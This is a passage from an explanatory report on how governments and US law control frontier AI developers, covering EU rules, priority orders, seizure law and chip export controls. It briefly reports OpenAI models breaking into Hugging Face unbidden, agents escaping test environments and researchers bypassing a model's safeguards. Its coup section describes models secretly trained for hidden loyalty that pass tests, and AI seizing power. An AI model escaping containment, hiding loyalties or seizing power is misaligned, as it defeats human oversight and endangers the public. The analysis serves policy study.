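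The exclusion does not exempt a developer just because it also sells to an army. The AI Office, part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, enforces a separate chapter on general-purpose models that companies put on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so officials may hear of a model while it is still in training. The developer must then test the model, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

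Companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access for its own evaluation, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. American officials had to improvise the power to make such an order from export law in June. In Europe, the grounds for an order are published and developers can appeal to the courts. The Commission's power covers many of the same dangers as the NSA's benchmark, including cyberattacks, but it is held by market regulators. They have the least power over internal use, because the act mostly does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

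### How much control each government has

The table gives the degree of control over each decision, with a company's own choice as the starting point.

| Decision | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No published approval rule | Informed if the company agrees | Informed, above the computing threshold |
| Internal use | Outside the registration rules | Informed if the company agrees | Mostly outside the act |
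| Public release at home | Veto, by the internet regulator since 2023 | Consulted if the company agrees | No prior veto |
| Withdrawal of a model on sale | Orders, by the internet regulator | No specific power | Orders, by the Commission since August 2026 |
| Transfer of technology abroad | Informed since October 2026; veto proposed for listed items | Veto over items under export control | Veto over items under export control, by member states |
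| Foreign takeover | Veto | Veto | Veto in many member states |
| Reading of national security | Almost every field, with the Party's rule first | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime | Left to member states |

On paper, the Commission's powers over a dangerous model already on sale are at least as clear as China's, and no European defence ministry or intelligence agency holds them. China's leaders could probably get any decision they wanted from a domestic developer, since no Chinese court is likely to protect a company as Judge Lin protected Anthropic. Their restraint over open weights is therefore more informative than the doctrine. But the Party could easily reverse it without passing a law, and outsiders might learn of the change only when a company stopped publishing its models.

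## Proposals for a single state-run AI project, and the law that would apply

None of the governments discussed so far had taken over a leading AI developer by the start of December 2026. Some forecasters expect the United States to do so, and some American writers and politicians want it to. A state-run project would give officials every decision about a model, including those on training and internal use that companies still make. Supporters of such a project usually define national security in military terms, as staying ahead of China, while most of the 2026 proposals for public ownership are about money.

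### The forecasts and proposals of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government-run project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at nearly all mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after.

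Aschenbrenner thought the change would begin with frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. Policymakers in Washington would grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, perhaps partly because Chinese spies had been discovered in American laboratories. The leading developers would then merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

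He did not think this required literal nationalization. The developers might contract with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Once the danger had passed, private firms would develop civilian uses, as Boeing had turned its bomber technology into airliners. He called his main claim a prediction, though he also argued at length that no other arrangement could work.

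In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), as MeriTalk reported. According to eWeek, the commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI companies and a "DX" rating for AI projects, the higher of the two ratings that move defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". This describes a very large procurement programme that would leave the companies in private hands.

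Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, expected less drastic government intervention. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they argued that the US government could meet its security goals by adding controls over AI developers a few at a time, while investors continued to own the companies.

### How the predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted the alarm, and Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face were close to the demonstrations he had described. He also foresaw that companies would cooperate "voluntarily" with a government that had ways to hurt them. But the developers have not merged or moved to a secure site, and the federal centre that tests their models is still small. The Pentagon has also excluded one of the leading developers from its supply chain, which is at odds with gathering them into a single project. However, his deadline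 is at least a year away, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast of "soft nationalization" fits 2026 better. Officials used procurement law, export controls and a review of new models to influence particular decisions, but did not take ownership of anything. The controls were less gradual than the forecast suggests, since the Commerce Department imposed its June order within a day of the first complaint. In August, members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The forecast is also easy to fulfil, because almost any new regulation would count as soft nationalization.

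Neither forecast has come true for the protection of model weights, which should have been among a security agency's first concerns. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging the U.S. government to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than "a private business decision".

### Public ownership in 2026

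OpenAI helped start the debate about public ownership. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" through which people would share in the gains from AI, and it reportedly might donate shares to start the fund, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies he named, and reports that Anthropic was staying out of the donation plan. By July Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading developer give 5% of its shares to the United States, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

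Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted the public to own 50% of the major AI companies through a tax paid in shares. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", a remark that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes disapprovingly. Trump's motive differs from Sanders's, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes it as a dealmaker's interest in profit. The article notes that the government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining firms and quantum computing companies.

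The government can own a small stake in a company without gaining any control over it. In August 2025 it turned $8.9 billion in promised grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%, with no board seats or voting rights, according to the newsletter Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. On those terms, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in a company whose models it reviews, without even giving officials a right to be told about a training run. A 50% stake with voting rights would come close to nationalization.

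Critics object to these plans for different reasons. David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Fortune (2026) suggested that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout. Quartz warned that allies might distrust a partly state-owned OpenAI for the same reasons Washington gave them to distrust the Chinese firm Huawei. This last objection has some force on security grounds, since American influence over AI depends partly on foreign customers.

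Others want the state to take over the companies completely. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the founders of both companies promised to protect the public from corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. They would nationalize the companies only if investors lose faith first, which would also make them cheaper to buy. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security agencies, would not wait. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the state should take the companies without paying their owners, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to do it. Like Aschenbrenner, he compares AI to a weapon, but he worries more about its American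 owners than about China.

### One project or several: theft and the race with China

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He argues that if China's main intelligence service made a developer's model weights its top target, the developer could not protect them without strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, some of which only the government could provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory already. A security officer would be wise to assume this is true, although outsiders cannot check it.

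Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, asked in a 2024 analysis whether the West should have one AGI project or several, and found the effect on security unclear. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, and secrets leaked from the original Manhattan Project. The government could also improve security at several companies without merging them, much as it already vets private defence contractors. Strict vetting would limit who could work on AI under any arrangement. Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to work with its own models in June, and a project open only to cleared Americans would exclude people like them altogether.

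A merger would do more to reduce competition between American companies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training partly because less careful rivals might continue, and a single project would have no domestic rivals. Hadshar agrees that this is an advantage, but points out that centralizing might speed up the race with China.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object mainly that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a serious risk of disaster, without acting. They say a huge secure compound would be easy to see, and they expect China to respond by spying, then sabotaging training runs, and if necessary attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it would deter each side from a bid for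 dominance.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence contradicts itself. A government would take the risks of a race only if it believed that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if so, China has a strong reason to attack before it loses, and both sides have reason to neglect safety. The winner might also fail to control what it had built, or use it to escape democratic limits at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, provided each could verify that the other was not building it.

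Verification is the weak point in this argument. Outsiders can see a data centre but not what its models can do, so each side might suspect the other of cheating, much as Gordon Dean distrusted a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. Aschenbrenner wants a clear American lead so that the project can use some of that time to work on safety. The lead may be short, since Chinese companies already publish models that compete with American ones on at least one test of hacking ability.

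The danger of provoking China also depends less on ownership than these writers suggest. If Beijing believed that OpenAI was a few months from a decisive weapon, it would have as much reason to sabotage OpenAI's data centres as a government's. The argument therefore counts against an open race for dominance, whoever runs it, and only partly against state control. A government that owned its project could at least negotiate limits on it directly with Beijing.

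### One project or several: safety and power

Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a year in which the dangers changed every week. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He argues that a single chain of command could weigh the test results and the theft together, whereas a company would see only part of the evidence and would also have to consider its customers.

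Who is at the top of that chain matters a great deal. In a state project, OpenAI's September pause would have been up to President Trump, who opposed slowing down. Having several developers also lets them find each other's mistakes, as Amazon did when its researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. In a secret project, fewer people could notice a fault, and they would have fewer ways to tell anyone.

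The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) offers an alternative to both a takeover and inaction. Its director, Christoph Winter, and his colleague Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need. This approach suits the uncertainty about AI better than a merger, which would be very hard to undo. Its drawback is that officials may use a power once they have it, even if the emergency it was meant for has not arrived.

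Aschenbrenner and Hadshar disagree most sharply about concentrated power. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for generations, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Hadshar considers the concentration of power the main reason to oppose a single project, because a merged project would combine the power of the leading companies with that of the state, whereas several developers can compete with and check one another.

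The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports Hadshar's argument. The company could refuse to drop its limits on domestic surveillance, and the public learned of the disagreement. In a merged project, individual researchers could resign, but there would be no separate company to refuse. Aschenbrenner's safeguards would also weaken as AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, because no person would have the chance to disobey an order that AI carried out. His worry about private executives is reasonable, but a law limiting what they may do with their models would address it without putting all the models under one authority.

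Adam Thierer objects to state control in principle. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major information technology has prompted calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

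### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Suppose the President orders Norwell, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, to give the Defense Department the weights of its model Heron within ten days. Norwell, which has always kept the weights on its own servers and sold only access to the model, refuses.

The President's lawyers would probably start with the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Title I of the act lets the President make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders when he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February but then used other laws, so that use of the act remains untested.

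The act's "national defense" requirement would be easy to meet. Congress has broadened the definition of the term over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that Presidents of both parties now use the act as a general economic tool. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives recent examples, including $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. If a President can call that pipeline essential to national defense, a President could easily make the same claim about Heron.

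According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the act itself, this condition applies when the President wants to control the general distribution of a material to civilians, so an order for one copy of Heron might not trigger it.

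Norwell's better defence is that it has never sold weights to anyone. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The department can direct otherwise, but a court might then consider whether the power to prioritise government orders includes the power to make a company sell something new. An order for ordinary access to Heron would be much easier to defend legally. An order for access without Norwell's usual restrictions, which is roughly what Hegseth wanted from Anthropic, would be harder to defend than that, but easier than an order for the weights.

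Norwell's engineers could also decline to help. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the President could not use it to make them work for the Defense Department. The department could run Heron if it had the weights and enough computers, but improving the model would be difficult without the people who built it.

In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would prevent casual use of the power, though Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely.

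### Information, money and an expiry date

The act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden relied on this power when he required developers to report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Officials could use it to ask Norwell how it trained Heron, what its tests found and how its staff use the model. The answers would cover much of what a review that starts only at release would miss. The act allows inspection of a company's property as well as its records, so officials might claim a right to examine the weights, but it would be hard to describe copying them to run the model as gathering information. The penalties are a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a company of Norwell's size, or up to a year in prison for an individual.

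Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies instead of orders. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for the act's programmes in fiscal 2027, and the government might use some of this to buy a stake in a developer that was willing to sell. But purchases and similar incentives generally need an act of Congress if they total more than $50 million for a single shortfall. The House bill would also set terms for buying shares.

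These temporary powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap law extended them to 11 December. The date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported the President's signature in early September. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot place new priority contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the act lapsed for about ten months from October 1990 and again in the autumn of 2025.

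A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. One of them lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. It could help developers pool their security work, agree on limits to training, or even form the consortium that Aschenbrenner imagined, but it would not help the President get Heron from Norwell if Norwell were unwilling.

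### Emergency economic powers and compensation

The President has broader powers over foreign dealings. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could stop Norwell from serving Chinese customers or taking a Saudi investor's money. But he could not use the act to take Heron for the government, because it permits confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only of property belonging to foreign people, organizations or countries that took part.

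If the President found a lawful way to take the weights, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Norwell would keep its own copy of Heron, so its loss would depend on how the government used the weights. The loss might be modest if the Defense Department used the model only on its own networks, but Norwell could lose most of its business if the department gave the weights to its competitors.

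Taking over the whole company would cost far more. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Courts normally award an owner the market value, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would fail under the present Constitution, even if Congress approved it. The government couldn't use the Defense Production Act to take the company either, because the Act no longer contains a power to seize property.

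### The steel seizure case

With no statute that clearly fits, the President might claim authority directly from the Constitution, as Truman did in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that being Commander in Chief did not let him seize private property to keep production going.

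Lawyers today rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a President's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action, doubtful when Congress had said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acted against Congress's will. Truman was in the last position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

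Norwell could make a similar argument, that Congress deliberately took away the authority the President is now claiming. The original Defense Production Act let the President requisition property, though Truman's lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The government could answer that ending a power isn't the same as forbidding its use, that Congress had never considered AI, and that judges usually defer to Presidents on foreign threats, as they did in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Norwell probably has the better case, because *Trump v. Hawaii* concerned the entry of foreigners under a broad statute, while the order for Heron would take an American company's property without such a statute.

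One old power of seizure survives under the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the President take over a plant if its owner refuses to fill an order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The law might conceivably cover a version of Heron built for the military, but it is a poor fit for a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users.

Even a clear court victory might come too late for Norwell. The steel companies got their mills back on the day of the ruling, nearly two months after the seizure. Heron's weights, however, are a file. Once the Defense Department had copied it, a judge could order the copies destroyed but could hardly confirm that none remained. Norwell would need a court order within the ten days, and would have to be willing to sue a government that could also restrict its exports. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation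 but complied with the June export order. If Congress passed a law transferring frontier models to the state, as it did with fissile material in 1946, Norwell would lose its argument from *Youngstown* and could do little more than dispute the price.

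## How advanced AI may change what counts as national security

A President's legal powers over an AI developer depend partly on what officials and judges accept as national security. The term already covers far more than it did in the 1940s, and advanced AI could change it again in four ways. Officials may treat an AI system as a threat in itself, even with no foreign government behind it. They may treat protecting computing power and economic output as a matter of national security. Security agencies may use AI in ways that endanger the country. Emergency measures may never lapse, because each new model brings a new emergency.

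### An AI system as the threat

Security agencies usually look for someone with a motive. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody had ordered the attack, so there was no hostile government to deter or spy to arrest. Training can give a model tendencies its developer did not intend, and a capable model may act on them before anyone notices. Much of American security law applies poorly to such an event. For example, the older of the two supply chain laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic concerns "an adversary", and the President's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad.

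Federal officials have used ordinary commercial law when AI models acted by themselves, but a drastic security power when they feared foreign users. The best-known federal inquiry into runaway models is run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline within a day of the first complaint because foreign intelligence services might use them.

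In September, Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. President Trump, who rejects the idea that AI is dangerous in itself, dismissed the risks as a "hoax" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In China, the Party journal *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival, but no exceptional measures have followed there either.

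There is a good argument for not treating such incidents as national security matters. A model that misbehaves is a faulty product, and other developers need to know exactly what went wrong. Air accident investigators publish their findings so that every airline can learn from one crash, whereas a security agency would tend to classify its findings. This argument fits the incidents of 2026 well, because OpenAI could still switch its models off. It would be much weaker if a model had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach. The NSA has relevant skills for that situation that a consumer regulator lacks, so the case would pass even Ullman's later and stricter test of whether a state's "organs of violence" can help.

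### Computing power and the chip-access rule of November 2026

If AI does a growing share of a country's research, production and military planning, the number of advanced chips the country can use limits how much of each it can do. The same chips can serve a shopping website and a weapons laboratory on the same day. Officials who can't tell the two uses apart may restrict the total computing power a rival can get.

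American export rules already limited which advanced chips Chinese companies could buy, but the companies could rent them from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had confirmed in May that chips for Chinese-headquartered firms needed a licence even outside China, in guidance from BIS (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November deals with renting directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains how it works:

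1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
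3. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several linked sites.
4. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
5. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying American-headquartered buyers are exempt.

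Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore branch of a Chinese online retailer, which uses them to recommend shoes. An American supplier that knows this now needs a licence to send the data centre more such chips. This applies even if the retailer has no connection with the Chinese army, because the rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters. Previously, the operator could largely choose its own customers, although BIS's claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal are "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster.

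By controlling the shipment of chips, BIS avoided the question of whether using a computer remotely counts as an export, which had troubled lawyers in June. The same rule removed an export category for the weights of certain AI models. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing it.

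BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The council can't make rules and the Treasury doesn't run export controls, so they needed Commerce to issue it. Agencies seldom disclose that others wrote their regulations, and the statement reads a little like a disclaimer.

The rule's official purpose was to stop customers from evading existing limits. This resembles the Cold War practice of denying an adversary useful technology, so sceptics can fairly doubt that the rule changes the meaning of national security. But Cold War officials could often point to a military use, whereas this rule counts computing power for any purpose. The government's other decisions give sceptics a stronger objection. In January 2026 it had relaxed its policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal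 to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Scott Wallsten, an economist, also mentions "revenue-sharing arrangements" for chip sales in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*. Under such arrangements, the government treats a strategic good at least partly as a commercial product.

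If officials extend the idea from chips to economic output in general, they will face Wolfers's objection that the label "national security" leaves out a policy's drawbacks. Nearly every tax, power station and training scheme affects how fast an economy can adopt AI. The chip rule has at least one visible drawback, since it makes buyers in five countries that are not in conflict with the United States ask for permission.

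### When the security agencies are the danger

A coup has always needed many people. Soldiers have to seize buildings and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn the other side. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also discussed the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. The report describes three routes:

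- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. They would carry out orders that people would have refused.
- Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. The model might pass this loyalty on to later models that it helps to build, and the armed forces might install them.
- A few people in a company or an agency could have sole use of a model far stronger than anyone else's, and set it to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy.

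Company executives could use the second and third routes as easily as generals could. Security agencies deserve particular attention because they already have weapons, work in secret, and may see new models before outside companies do under the American review framework. The report recommends that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that governments divide control of military AI so that no one person commands too much of it.

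No one is known to have attempted such a coup, and the first route depends on armed forces automating much of their work. Domestic surveillance is a more immediate worry and was one of the two points on which the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree. Wallsten argues that the Pentagon's response signaled to every developer which safety commitments would "survive contact with political pressure". Steven Cash, who once worked for the CIA, asks in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI.

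Defenders of the agencies reply that somebody must be able to stop a hostile state or a private company with a dangerous model, and an army without advanced AI might be unable to. This is a serious argument for the armed forces to have AI, but not for them to have systems that obey one person, which is what Davidson and his colleagues oppose. In an online discussion of their report, *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor added that a would-be dictator would also be at risk. He would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and would have few people left to control them, so the systems could seize it for themselves.

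Calling this danger a "national security" matter would probably be a mistake, because the label would suggest that another security body should handle it with the same secrecy and special powers. Courts, elections and a divided military command are more promising remedies.

### Deeks on secrecy and accountability

Those remedies depend on someone outside the agencies finding out what they do, and AI makes this harder. National security decisions are already a "black box" to the public, because most of the information is classified and the executive is hard to oversee. In *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2025) argues that AI puts a second black box inside the first, since even the officials who use a model may not understand how it reaches its answers.

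Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to choose which travellers to investigate. A traveller can't challenge the choice because she doesn't know a model made it. A senator on the intelligence committee may have clearance to ask about it. But if the agency's staff can tell him only that the model scored well in tests, he learns little about whether the choice was lawful or sensible. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how common such uses are. Patel (2025) notes in a book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, that agencies are racing to adopt AI and do most of this work in classified settings.

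Deeks accepts that agencies need secrets, and looks for ways to hold them to public law values such as legality, competence and the duty to give reasons. She wants Congress to set rules for the riskiest uses of AI. She also sees technology companies and allied governments as possible checks, because they may know about a secret programme without belonging to the agency that runs it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the value and the weakness of this check. The public learned about the argument over surveillance because Anthropic refused, but the company then lost its place in the military's supply chain.

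People who think secrecy is necessary reply that an enemy who knows how a targeting model works can disguise a missile launcher to fool it. A foreign service might also learn much from details that look trivial by themselves, which is why the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions in an old programme in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Congressional committees, inspectors general and agency lawyers can check secret work without publishing it. AI may make their job easier, because an auditor can run a model a thousand times on invented cases, which nobody can do with a human analyst.

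These are good reasons to hide a model's weaknesses and the targets it helps to find, but they hardly justify hiding the rules on when an agency may use a model against its own country's citizens. Knowing those rules would not help an enemy much. The argument about auditors works only if the auditors have access to the model and enough staff to test it.

### Emergency measures that become routine

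Governments justify emergency powers partly by promising that the emergency will end, as floods and wars do. But AI developers release stronger models every few months. If one model's hacking ability justified a special measure in June, a better model in September seems to justify it again, so a temporary measure can become permanent without officials planning it.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks this had already begun by the summer. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), he describes an "ad hoc licensing regime" that replaced the old freedom to train, test and release a model. The government suspended no law and issued no emergency decree, he writes, and companies may still release their models, but in practice they must satisfy standards that officials wrote in secret. He told the Wall Street Journal that a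 model now counts as "secure" when the government says so.

The terms on which the Commerce Department lifted its June order support him. The order lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's promise to work with officials on protocols also covers "future models" and has no end date. New warnings have also followed. *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026) reported that by 3 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to codes that can resist quantum computers.

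However, the government has also dropped measures. It withdrew the June order, loosened chip sales to China in January, and in November formally removed most of Biden's worldwide licensing scheme for chips, which it had never enforced. Models of a given strength can also become less dangerous once software companies have fixed the flaws that such models can find, and the NSA could then raise its threshold. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does, because the threshold is classified.

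Routine reviews of new models are not always worse than emergency ones. A statute with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal would make the reviews permanent, but it would also bring them under ordinary law. Rinehart's complaint applies to routine reviews that lack these protections.

### Has AI left ordinary politics?

According to securitization theory, an issue becomes a security issue when leaders persuade an audience that survival is at stake and officials then act outside ordinary political rules.

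American leaders spoke about AI in grand terms in the autumn of 2026, but the danger they described was mostly that of falling behind. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote in mid-September, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 22 September he promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). A week later he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

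Trump invoked American leadership to argue against restrictions, whereas speakers usually invoke survival to win support for new restrictions or sacrifices. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, explains that if leadership in technology is a security imperative, the government can call any slowing of American AI strategically dangerous. People who regard AI itself as the threat make a rival claim about survival, which Trump told the public not to believe.

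Officials made little attempt to persuade anyone to accept the exceptional measures. Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter, and the White House has not published its review framework. Officials didn't need the public's agreement because they relied largely on powers Congress had already granted. Securitization theorists call this institutionalized securitization. Trump made nearly the same point when he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

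By this test, officials have moved the release of the leading American closed models partly out of ordinary politics, but most other AI policy remains within it. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases, and members of Congress are arguing over several bills. Trump's main agreement with the industry is a one-page voluntary accord with no penalties or timetable. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it in late September. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Companies would be unlikely to risk that if they thought they were under emergency rule.

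### Two forecasts

One forecast is that security agencies will absorb civilian policy on AI because they know the most about dangerous capabilities, can keep secrets, and are hard for politicians to refuse. As AI spreads into schools, hospitals and banks, each of those fields would then have a security adviser whose advice outsiders could not inspect.

On 4 October, Trump took what looks like a step in that direction by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is another of its leaders. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. Two weeks later, Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence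 chief steering AI*, was already describing Clayton as the man in charge of the policy. Consulting religious organizations about AI is far outside the traditional duties of a director of national intelligence.

The opposite forecast is that the meaning of "national security" will broaden so much that economic and civilian bodies take the lead. Generals know little about electricity prices, bank failures or unemployment. If AI leads officials to treat these as security matters, they will have to rely on the departments that understand them, and those departments will gain security powers.

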